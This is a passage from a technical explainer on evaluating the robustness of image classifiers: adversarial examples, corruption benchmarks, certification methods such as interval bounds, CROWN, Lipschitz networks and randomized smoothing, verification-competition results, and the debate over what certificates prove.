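# Robustness evaluation of image classifiers: what certificates, metrics and test sets can and cannot show

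## What is robustness in an image classifier, and what has to be measured?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label, such as "panda" or "ostrich", from a fixed list. Since 2012, when a neural network won the field's main competition, nearly all serious classifiers have been deep neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. They are highly accurate on pictures like the ones they learned from. A classifier is robust if its answers stay right when its input changes in ways that should not matter.

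Official definitions are broader than that. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, quote a draft ISO standard that defines robustness by how well an AI system maintains its performance "under any circumstances". Nobody can test every circumstance, so research groups choose which ones to test, and they have chosen differently. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2025), in *A.I. Robustness*, analysed 560 papers and found the notion of robustness "ill-defined".

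### From pixels to a label

To a computer, a grey picture is a list of numbers, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. A colour picture has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gives the usual description of what a network does with these numbers. They pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple nonlinear function, most often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the classifier returns the class with the largest number. With three classes, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier returns the first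 class.

The way these final numbers are calculated does not guarantee that predictions with a score of 0.97 are right 97% of the time. People still tend to read the numbers as probabilities, or as the model's confidence.

Three collections of images appear throughout this literature. MNIST contains small grey images of handwritten digits, 784 pixels each, in ten classes. CIFAR-10 contains small colour images, also in ten classes. ImageNet is a very large collection of photographs, and the version most researchers test on has 1,000 classes. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images a model classifies correctly.

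### What can change in a picture

Modern research on robustness began when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would change the label a network gave it. They started with correctly classified images and used an optimisation procedure to look for nearby images with a different label. They found one for every sample they tried, usually so close to the original that a person could hardly tell the two apart, and called these images adversarial examples.

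In their comparison on one small MNIST network, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, while changes found by the search, with an average size of 0.058 on the same scale, caused an error on every image. Even when they added so much noise that people could barely read the digits, the classifier still got 51% of them right. So a model can tolerate large random changes and still fail on tiny chosen ones. Adversarial examples of this kind are *worst-case perturbations*, meaning that a person or algorithm picks the change because it harms this particular model. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent theoretical treatment of them.

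A *common corruption* is a degradation of an image that nobody designed to fool the model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard collection, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet photographs, each at five levels of severity. Most have an everyday cause. Gaussian noise appears in low light, motion blur when the camera moves quickly, frost when ice crystals form on a lens, and compression artefacts when software saves a file as a JPEG. Later papers often count 19 types because the benchmark also includes one spare for each of its four categories. The score is the classifier's average accuracy over randomly drawn photographs and corruptions.

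Under a *distribution shift*, the pictures come from a different source than the training images did. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) gives the example of a network that learned from sunny-day photographs and may struggle in the rain. Tocchetti and colleagues mention a Tesla whose driving software mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. A clear example among test sets is ImageNet-R, which *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes as 30,000 paintings, sketches, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Unlike a foggy ImageNet-C photograph, an embroidered goldfish has no clean original to compare it with, so researchers have to compare accuracy on the renditions with accuracy on different pictures of the same classes.

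Sources draw the lines between these categories differently. Wang and colleagues cite a German standard that classifies changes in the underlying data as corruption robustness, while *TASTE* (2026), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, treats both corruptions and attacks as forms of distribution shift. How the images were altered matters more than the label, so recent studies often run several tests side by side. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) tests medical classifiers on ordinary, corrupted and adversarially attacked images, because a feature that is fragile under attack is not necessarily fragile under blur.

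### How far apart are two images?

We need a distance between images to say that a change is small. The usual choices are the Lp distances, which compare two images pixel by pixel. L0 counts the pixels that differ. L2 is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L-infinity is the largest single change.

Take a grey image with only four pixels and alter it in two ways.

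| Change | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 0.1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| One pixel by 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

For the upper row, L2 is the square root of 4 × 0.01, which is 0.2. For the lower row, it is the square root of 0.04, which is also 0.2. A faint change everywhere and a stronger change in one spot can therefore have the same L2 size.

This matters for any test that sets a *perturbation budget*, usually written epsilon, which is the largest distance from the original that the test allows. An L2 budget of 0.2 allows both changes, an L-infinity budget of 0.1 allows only the faint one, and an L0 budget of 1 allows only the single-pixel one. The difference between these measures grows with the size of the picture. On an MNIST digit, changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L2 distance of 2.8, and flipping eight pixels from black to white gives 2.83.

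Perturbation sizes also have to be compared in the same units. Some papers measure pixel values from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255, so the biomedical study's budget of 4/255 is about 0.016 on the first scale and 4 on the second. Szegedy and colleagues divided the sum of squared pixel changes by the number of pixels before taking the square root, so their 0.058 corresponds to an L2 distance of about 1.6.

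### Stable answers and correct answers

With a distance and a budget in hand, robustness at a single image has an exact definition. A classifier f is *locally robust* at an image x, for budget epsilon, if

f(x') = f(x) for every x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ epsilon.

A classifier is locally robust at an image if no allowed change to the image alters the label it assigns. The formula does not include the true label, so a classifier that labels every image "seven" is locally robust at every image and for every budget, although it is right on only about one in ten MNIST images.

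Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use by what they compare with the model's answer on the altered image, f(x'). This can be the model's answer on the original image, f(x), as in local robustness, the true label of the original image, or the true label of the altered image. Only the last comparison establishes that the model is wrong about the altered image. The definitions agree when the model classifies the original image correctly and the small change does not affect the true label. Both conditions are plausible for tiny changes to clear photographs, but they do not hold in general. Diochnos and colleagues showed on a simple logical learning problem that the definitions can give very different results for the same classifier.

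*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that most of the literature compares f(x'), the model's prediction for the altered image, with the label of the original. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) separates two reasons a model can fail at an image under that convention. Either the model misclassifies the unaltered image, or the image lies so close to a decision boundary (the border between regions with different labels) that an allowed change moves it across.

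Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly and is locally robust on 60 of those 90. It is also locally robust on 4 of the 10 images it gets wrong, so its wrong answers on those 4 are stable. Its clean accuracy is 90%, and its answers are stable on 64% of the images. Its answers are both correct and stable on 60%, which is the figure most people have in mind when they ask how robust a model is.

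Wang and colleagues report an argument by Klas Leino and colleagues that no classifier can be locally robust everywhere unless it gives the same answer to every input. Any other classifier has a decision boundary, and there are always points arbitrarily close to it. Evaluations therefore count the test images around which the classifier is robust. This count depends on the images, so it matters where they came from.

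### Threat models and robust accuracy

A claim that a model is robust means little without a *threat model*, which specifies what the model is supposed to be robust to. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe it as a set of assumptions about an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker's goal may be to get any wrong label or one particular wrong label. Capabilities are usually given as an Lp distance and a budget, which is the largest change to the image allowed under that distance. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can at most submit images and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming full knowledge, following an old rule in cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

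Specifying a threat model also makes a robustness claim falsifiable. If a team claims robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, a critic can refute this by showing a misclassified image within that distance of the original. A misclassified image that is close in L-infinity but outside the L2 budget does not refute the claim, though it may well show that the system is useless in practice.

Carlini and colleagues grant that the Lp threat model is highly limited, since real attackers have no reason to stay within its limits. They argue that it is still useful because a model that fails even under this threat model will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. That seems right, and it makes the test better at exposing weak models than at showing that a model is robust.

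*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after a given attack within a given budget. It depends on both the attack and the budget. In the example above, 30 images were correct but unstable. If an attack finds the damaging change for only 20 of them, the measured robust accuracy is 70%, although the true worst-case figure is 60%.

The main way to raise accuracy on adversarial examples is *adversarial training*, which generates such examples against the model as it learns and trains the model on them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this fast enough to be practical. One of their MNIST networks misclassified 89.4% of adversarial digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. After adversarial training, a network of the same kind misclassified 17.9%. Training on random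 noise of the same maximum size left the error between 86% and 91%.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard mathematical form. Write L for the loss, a number that is large when the model scores the correct class badly, and θ for the weights. Training then means solving

min over θ of the average, over images x with labels y, of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

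The inner step looks for the most damaging allowed change δ to each image. The outer step adjusts the weights so that this change does little harm. In 2017 the method reached robust accuracies of more than 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks the team ran.

### Proving, attacking and sampling

The inner maximum makes evaluation hard. A single MNIST digit has far too many allowed images around it to try them all, and Carlini and colleagues note that computing the exact worst case is usually intractable.

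A *certificate* is a mathematical proof that no change within some distance alters the model's answer on one image. An attack is a search for a change that does alter it. As Carlini and Wagner put it, a proof gives a lower bound on robustness and a successful attack gives an upper bound. If a proof covers every change up to 0.05 and an attack succeeds at 0.12, the smallest change that alters the answer is between 0.05 and 0.12. A failed attack gives no bound, because the harmful change may not exist or the search may have missed it.

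Sampling takes less computation. The tester draws changes at random, or from a fixed collection such as ImageNet-C, and records how often the model is right. A few hundred or a few thousand draws estimate an average well but provide very little information about rare failures. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching that failure, so in practice the tester cannot distinguish the system from one that never fails. An average may be exactly what a buyer needs if the concern is ordinary bad weather, but it is nearly worthless for assessing robustness to an attacker, as the 2013 comparison with random noise showed.

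### Three gaps

In *Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision*, a master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, Chaparro Quiñones (2020) defined guaranteeing robustness as having "measurable and precise certainty that the application will behave as expected". The thesis identified three gaps between this demanding standard and the methods available at the time: how to determine whether a dataset is informative, which metric to use, and how to interpret the results.

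The thesis's own small experiment is affected by all three gaps. Chaparro Quiñones trained the same type of network on four datasets and attacked each model on ten images, one per class, using a well-known attack at its default settings. On MNIST the reported accuracy fell from 99.99% to 23.96%. On Pentomino, a set of artificial images of simple shapes, it rose from 89.98% to 98.19%. The thesis suggests that the shapes may resist attack or that the attack may have needed tuning, but ten images are too few to tell. It is also unclear what the reported accuracy measures. The share of ten images classified correctly can only be a multiple of 10%, so these figures must measure something else, possibly the average softmax score. Chaparro Quiñones considered the lack of a reliable standard metric the most urgent of the three gaps, because without one nobody could confirm that a proposed defence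 had improved anything.

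## What does a robustness certificate prove?

Chaparro Quiñones asked for "precise certainty", and the closest thing the field has to offer is a certificate. Such a proof is narrow: it holds for one model, one image, one way of measuring distance and one budget, and it can cover a wrong answer as well as a right one. To turn such proofs into a score, researchers choose a radius and count the test images that the model classifies correctly and that they can certify at that radius. This share is the certified accuracy. (Whether it tells a user enough about a deployed system is a separate matter.)

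Most of the proofs concern the *margin*, which is the model's raw score for the right class minus its score for some other class. If the margin stays positive for every allowed image, the model cannot predict that other class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so each image has nine margins. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) counts an image as certified only if all nine provably stay positive, and scores the image by the largest budget, on a grid from 0 to 16/255, at which they do.

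Computing the smallest margin over all allowed images is NP-hard, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, so nobody expects to find an algorithm that solves every case in reasonable time as networks grow. Certification tools therefore usually compute a lower bound, a number that the margin cannot fall below. A positive lower bound certifies the image, but a negative one is inconclusive because the image may be vulnerable or the bound may just be too low.

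### Interval bounds

*Interval bound propagation* gives a lower bound with the least computation. It replaces each pixel value with the range of values the budget allows, then computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain each unit's output.

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show how this works. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero.

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

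h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

m = h1 − 2·h2 − 0.1

A positive margin m means the classifier picks the right class. For the input (0.6, 0.4), h1 is 1.0 and h2 is 0.2, so m is 0.5. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 lets each coordinate of the input change by up to 0.1.

1. x1 lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x2 between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. x1 + x2 lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and x1 − x2 between 0 and 0.4. ReLU leaves both ranges as they are, because neither contains a negative number.
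3. The margin is lowest when h1 is as small as possible and h2 as large as possible, which gives 0.8 − 2 × 0.4 − 0.1 = −0.1.

The bound is negative, so certification fails, but no allowed input has a margin of −0.1. That margin would require h1 to be 0.8, which needs x1 = 0.5, and h2 to be 0.4, which needs x1 = 0.7. Interval arithmetic treats the two hidden units as if they could reach their worst values independently, although both depend on the same inputs. In a deep network this error builds up from layer to layer.

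### Linear relaxation

The remedy is to keep each unit's output as a formula in the inputs for as long as possible. In the example, the ranges from step 2 show that neither hidden unit ever receives a negative number. Both units are *active* throughout, meaning that ReLU passes their values on unchanged, and the margin simplifies to

m = (x1 + x2) − 2(x1 − x2) − 0.1 = −x1 + 3·x2 − 0.1.

This is lowest at x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0.3, where it equals +0.1. That is the true minimum, and because it is positive, it certifies the image, which interval bounds could not do.

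Things get harder when a unit's range includes both negative and positive numbers, because ReLU then has a kink inside the range and no single straight line describes it. *Linear relaxation* encloses the kinked function between two straight lines and carries the lines forward. Keep the same hidden units, but take the input (0.5, 0.5), a budget of 0.2 and the margin m = h1 − h2 − 0.5. Now x1 − x2 lies between −0.4 and 0.4. The lowest straight line that stays above ReLU on this range is half of (x1 − x2) plus 0.2. Putting it in place of h2 gives

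m ≥ (x1 + x2) − 0.5(x1 − x2) − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.7.

With both inputs at their minimum of 0.3, the bound is −0.1. Interval arithmetic would have given −0.3, so the lines tighten the bound, but not enough to certify the image.

CROWN is a widely used method of this kind. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a refinement called α-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes of the lines by gradient ascent to raise the bound. The adjustable slope is that of the lower line, which stays below ReLU at any slope between 0 and 1. In the example, only the upper line affects the result, so α-CROWN would not improve it.

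### Complete verification

What does settle the example is to treat the two sides of the kink separately.

- If x1 is at least x2, then h2 = x1 − x2 and the margin is 2·x2 − 0.5. Since x2 is at least 0.3, the margin is at least 0.1.
- If x1 is less than x2, then h2 = 0 and the margin is x1 + x2 − 0.5, which is again at least 0.1.

The margin is positive in both cases, so the image is certified. A method is *complete* if, given enough time, it always ends with a proof or a counterexample. Splitting on every undecided unit is complete, but each split can double the number of cases, so 20 undecided units can produce more than a million.

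*Branch and bound* limits this. The program computes a quick linear bound for the whole problem and splits on one unit only if the bound is negative. It then computes a new bound for each half, drops any half with a positive bound and continues with the rest. The tool α,β-CROWN works this way on graphics processors. Its β part adds the condition that defines each case, such as "x1 is at least x2", to the linear bounds. For smaller networks the tool can also pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver, a general optimisation program that represents each undecided unit by a variable that is either 0 or 1.

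In practice, verification needs a time limit. Ladner and colleagues report α,β-CROWN results for six networks, each tested on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 (about 5%) timed out. For one wide CIFAR-10 network, the share was 14.33%. That network has a certified accuracy of 60.28% at an L-infinity budget of 2/255, but its true worst-case accuracy could be as high as 74.61%, because any of the unfinished images might be classified robustly.

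### Lipschitz bounds

A different approach avoids examining the allowed images altogether. A function has a *Lipschitz constant* of at most K if its output never changes by more than K times the distance between two inputs. If the margin is 0.5 and K is 2, then any change that brings the margin to zero must have a size of at least 0.25. In general,

certified radius = margin / K.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) applies this rule with L2 distances and, for more than two classes, takes the smallest radius over all the competing classes. Once K is known, computing a certificate requires only one run of the network (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026).

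A good K is hard to find. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues note in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) that computing a network's exact constant is also NP-hard. The usual substitute is to bound how much each layer can stretch distances and multiply the bounds. In the first example above, the hidden layer stretches distances by at most √2 and the output layer by at most √5, so K is at most √10, or about 3.16. The margin of 0.5 then gives a certified L2 radius of 0.158. This radius happens to be exact, because the input (0.65, 0.25) is 0.158 away and has a margin of zero.

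The product of the layers' bounds is usually much too large. Suppose one layer stretches horizontal differences tenfold and leaves vertical ones unchanged, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they stretch every difference tenfold, but the product of their bounds is 100, so the certified radius is ten times too small. This problem doesn't arise in the first example because its hidden layer stretches all directions equally.

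Designers of Lipschitz networks build that property in. They use *orthogonal* weight matrices, which preserve all lengths, so each layer's bound is 1 and so is the product. Earlier methods obtained such matrices by converting ordinary ones during training, which is slow. Hu and colleagues updated the orthogonal matrices directly, which adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. They also replaced convolutions, the operations that normally combine neighbouring pixels, with shifts of part of the image data by one position. They proved that, for a single channel with wrap-around edges, a shift (with or without a change of sign) is the only convolution that preserves all distances. Their largest network has about two billion parameters, whereas most earlier Lipschitz systems had 32 million or fewer.

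### Randomized smoothing

Interval, linear and Lipschitz bounds all require access to the network's layers. *Randomized smoothing* needs only its answers, and it certifies a new classifier made out of the old one. Take an image x, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and record the label that the base classifier f returns. Repeat this with fresh noise many times and return the most common label. Written out, the smoothed classifier is

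g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + δ) = c), where δ is Gaussian noise.

Let p_A be the probability of that top class. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, give the standard formula for the certified L2 radius, which Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), for p_A of at least 0.5.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(p_A) is the value below which a share p_A of the distribution lies. For p_A = 0.99, that value is 2.326. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16, so no change with an L2 norm below 1.16 alters g's answer.

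Moving the image also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it. If the move is short compared with σ, the two clouds overlap heavily, so the share of copies with a given label cannot change much. In the worst case, a move of length r lowers the top class's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). In the example, a move of 0.5 can lower it from 0.99 to no lower than 0.91. A move of 1.16 can lower it to 0.5, and then another class may become the top class.

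The tester cannot compute p_A exactly, so they estimate it. In a common procedure, which *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* also follows, the tester first draws 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the top class. They then draw N new copies (10,000 in that paper) and count how often the classifier predicts that class. A statistical formula converts this count into a lower bound on p_A. The *error rate* α, usually 0.001, is the largest allowed probability that the bound is above the true p_A. If the lower bound is under 0.5, the classifier abstains.

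Suppose the top class comes up in 9,900 of 10,000 draws. The estimate of p_A is 0.99, but its lower bound is about 0.9865, and using the bound instead of the estimate reduces the radius from 1.16 to 1.11. The error rate applies to each image separately, so on average up to ten of every 10,000 certificates may overstate the radius.

Sampling also limits the certified radius. Even if all N draws return the same class, p_A may be slightly below 1. A class with probability p comes up N times in a row with probability p^N, so at error rate α we can rule out only values of p for which p^N is below α. The lower bound on p_A therefore cannot exceed α^(1/N). With N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8. However stable the classifier is, the certified radius is then at most 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ is 0.5. With N = 10,000 the limit is about 3.2σ, so ten times as many draws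 add only 0.6σ. Summaries that average radii, such as the average certified radius, therefore depend on N.

More noise raises the cap on the certified radius but makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers p_A and accuracy. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) addresses this trade-off with a second network that chooses the noise level for each image, from 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 on CIFAR-10. The paper reports strong results at both small and large radii, which a single noise level cannot achieve.

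The simple formula assumes that all the remaining probability belongs to one rival class. Delattre and colleagues discuss a version that uses the runner-up's probability p_B as well:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

If p_A is 0.45 and p_B is 0.10, the simple formula certifies nothing, but this one gives a radius of 0.29 for σ = 0.5. However, it is statistically more demanding because the tester needs valid bounds for several classes at once. The safe way to get them is to divide α by the number of classes, which is 1,000 for ImageNet. Delattre and colleagues use a smaller divisor by grouping unlikely classes together.

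### Cost, network size and tightness

Interval propagation takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but it is the loosest of these methods. Linear relaxation is tighter but needs more time and memory. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, judge both infeasible for complex networks or high-dimensional data. Complete verification removes the looseness if it finishes, but it can take a very long time. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify one group of CIFAR-10 networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds reduced the total to 208 hours and did not change the ranking of the best networks.

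Lipschitz certificates require almost no extra computation at test time, and Cullen and colleagues report that they are up to an order of magnitude faster than smoothing. However, the designer has to build the whole network around the bound, and the certified radii are often smaller than those from smoothing. LipNeXt shows that network size is no longer an obstacle.

Smoothing works with almost any network, but it requires thousands of runs per image. These can run in parallel. Stronger versions first clean up each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, which adds more computation. In the ImageNet timings of *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), the diffusion version took about 8.5 times as long as plain smoothing and had the best certified accuracy in that comparison. For a large network that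 nobody wants to retrain from scratch, smoothing is usually the only realistic choice, if a small probability of error is acceptable.

### Certified accuracies in 2026

The table gives leading results for certificates without a probability of error. All budgets are on the pixel scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | Ladner and colleagues |
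| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

The L2 and L-infinity rows are not comparable. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing each of them by 2/255 gives an L2 distance of 0.43, about three times the L2 budget of 36/255. But that L2 budget allows a single number to change by 36/255, which exceeds the L-infinity budget of 2/255.

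The L-infinity results come from *certified training*, which computes the loss from the lower bounds on the margins and so overestimates the worst case. Adversarial training may underestimate it, because it trains on a damaging change found by search, and a worse one may exist. Surprisingly, the loose interval bounds currently work best for certified training. The networks in the table's L-infinity rows were trained with MTL-IBP, which minimises a weighted average of the adversarial and certified losses. The weight controls the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy.

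Certified accuracy has improved very little at a budget of 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues list 34.97% for plain interval training in 2021, and they raised this to 35.35% by tuning the method carefully. The best figure in the table is 35.49%. Newer methods make a difference at 2/255, where plain interval training reached 55.99% in their tests and MTL-IBP reached 64.54%.

These figures are also somewhat inflated, because Kaulen and colleagues tuned their training settings on the test images. This is common practice in the area, and they followed it to make their results comparable with earlier ones. When they tuned on separate images, results at 2/255 were worse for every method. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance.

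Progress on L2 certificates has been faster, partly because of extra data. The CIFAR-10 network in the table has 512 million parameters and was trained on additional images from a diffusion model. Without those images, the best LipNeXt network certified 73.2% at 36/255. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two budgets. At a radius of 1, their network certified 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network. The gain at 36/255 is much smaller, because an earlier network with generated training data had already reached 40.7%. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added about one percentage point at each budget. Even at 36/255, the ImageNet network both classifies correctly and certifies fewer than half of the test images. That budget corresponds to changing every number in a typical 224-by-224 colour picture by less than a tenth of one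 step on the 0-to-255 scale.

### The verification competition

Since 2020, developers of verification tools have compared them at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. A task consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and running out of time scores zero. Each group of tasks counts equally, and the best tool in each group gets 100 points.

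α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026, with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track. It had already won four times in a row by 2024, according to Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, and it also came first in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues' report on the 2025 competition, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Second place in 2026, with 2,278.6 points, went to a newcomer called Vibecheck. A team at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT came third with 1,813.6 points.

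α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This is not a certified accuracy. Many tasks have nothing to do with images, and the people who propose them often remove easy cases. Even so, SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs one attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, solved 46%.

The networks are mostly small. The two vision transformers, a type of network common in current image systems, have fewer than 80,000 parameters each and a clean accuracy of about 60% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 networks have up to 3.8 million parameters. One ImageNet network has 138 million, but it is used in only 18 tasks, some of which allow changes to only one pixel.

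The competition also shows that verification software can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, one for α,β-CROWN and none for Vibecheck. The count may miss some errors, because the right answer to most tasks is unknown and a false proof is detected only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Two groups of tasks address this problem. One contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find, and the other consists of logic puzzles with known answers, translated into networks.

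Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a margin very close to zero can be computed as positive on one system and negative on another. The organisers now check each counterexample on a fixed software version. In the longer term, they want tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

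## Does a certificate show that the model will behave as expected in use?

A supplier who calls an image classifier "certified" may lead a buyer to believe any of four things:

- its answer is stable near a particular image;
- that answer is correct;
- the model will do well on images it has not seen yet;
- the system around it is fit for its purpose.

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable. Many certificates, together with a labelled test set and some assumptions about future images, also support a forecast of how well the model will perform. Showing that the model is correct on a new image or fit for its purpose requires other evidence.

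### Stable but wrong

Cullen and colleagues argue that a certified radius is only a safe distance from the nearest change of label. Researchers often describe it as a safe distance from the nearest adversarial example, which assumes that the image is clean and that the model classifies it correctly. Testers can check both assumptions because they know the true labels, but a system in use does not have those labels.

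Suppose a clean photograph of a stop sign is an L2 distance of 0.3 from the nearest image the model labels "speed limit". An attacker changes the photograph by 0.5, which moves it 0.2 past the decision boundary. The system receives only the altered photograph and returns "speed limit". A certifier can correctly certify this wrong answer up to a radius of 0.2, the distance back to the nearest image the model labels "stop sign".

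Cullen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a classifier returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every image. Its output doesn't depend on the image, as with the classifier that labels everything "seven". With σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula still gives it a radius of 0.34 on every image, even pictures of static. A tester could detect the problem by measuring certified accuracy, but this requires the true labels.

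Attacked images may tend to have smaller certified radii, because they often lie just past a decision boundary. Cullen and colleagues accept the radius as a rough way to rank images by risk, but they know of no theory that supports this, and an attacker who moves an image further past the boundary gets a larger radius. They think a user can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate.

They also argue that certificates can make a system less secure. An attacker who sees the certificates learns where not to search, so only trusted people should have access to them. A buyer who hears the word "guarantee" may also drop other safeguards, which would make certification "security theater". They compare this second risk to privacy guarantees, which companies can use as advertising, but give no data on how buyers of certified models behave.

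### The case for certifying anyway

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, had already defended this line of research. They concede that its practical impact is unclear: developers deploy vulnerable models anyway, and few use certified defences. Much like Carlini and colleagues, they treat resistance to small Lp changes as a minimal requirement: a model that an unnoticeable change can fool is not ready for security-critical work. (A later section asks whether small Lp changes really are unnoticeable.)

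Their other main argument is that a sound certificate remains valid against every future attack within its budget, which no attack-based test can guarantee. Robust accuracy measured with today's attacks may fall when someone invents a better one. This happens in a cycle where one team publishes a defence, another breaks it and a third repairs it.

Two papers seem to contradict each other about systems that certify each image as it arrives and refuse to answer if certification fails. Mangal and colleagues prove that if such a system answers, the image is not an adversarial example. Cullen and colleagues say that a certificate gives no information about whether someone has attacked the image.

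If the attacker moved the original image by at most ε, the original lies within ε of the image the classifier receives. A certificate of radius ε for the received image therefore guarantees that both images get the same label. In the stop-sign example, the attacker moved the photograph by 0.5. A system that requires a radius of 0.5 rejects the altered photograph, because its radius can be at most 0.2. A system that requires only 0.2 accepts the photograph and misclassifies it.

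The theorem holds only if the attacker stays within the radius that the system checks. Cullen and colleagues accept the theorem under that condition and dispute only whether attackers will meet it. They are right about an attacker who can submit any image, because nothing keeps that attacker within the radius. Mangal and colleagues are right where something else limits the change, such as a compression step with a known maximum error. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the model will give the changed image the same label as the original, and that label may be wrong.

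The certified limit also has to use a distance that suits the changes expected in use. Cullen and colleagues calculate how much of one Lp budget is covered by a certificate for a different Lp distance. For a 224-by-224 colour picture, an L2 certificate of radius 1 covers L-infinity changes only up to about 0.0026, or two thirds of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. Changing every value by one full step would exceed the certified radius. Lp certificates are also unlikely to cover rotations or shifts of the picture. Certification therefore ends the cycle of attack and defence only for changes within the certified budget.

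Refusing to answer without a certificate also makes a model less useful. LipNeXt's best ImageNet network correctly classifies and certifies 41.2% of test images at an L2 radius of 36/255. If it answered only when it could certify its prediction at that radius, it would refuse or misclassify the other 58.8%, even without an attacker. Mangal and colleagues note that an attacker can deliberately cause more refusals.

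### From test images to future images

Certificates are more useful for predicting average performance. Mangal and colleagues prove that, over the whole population of images from which the test set comes,

certified accuracy on clean images ≤ accuracy on attacked images,

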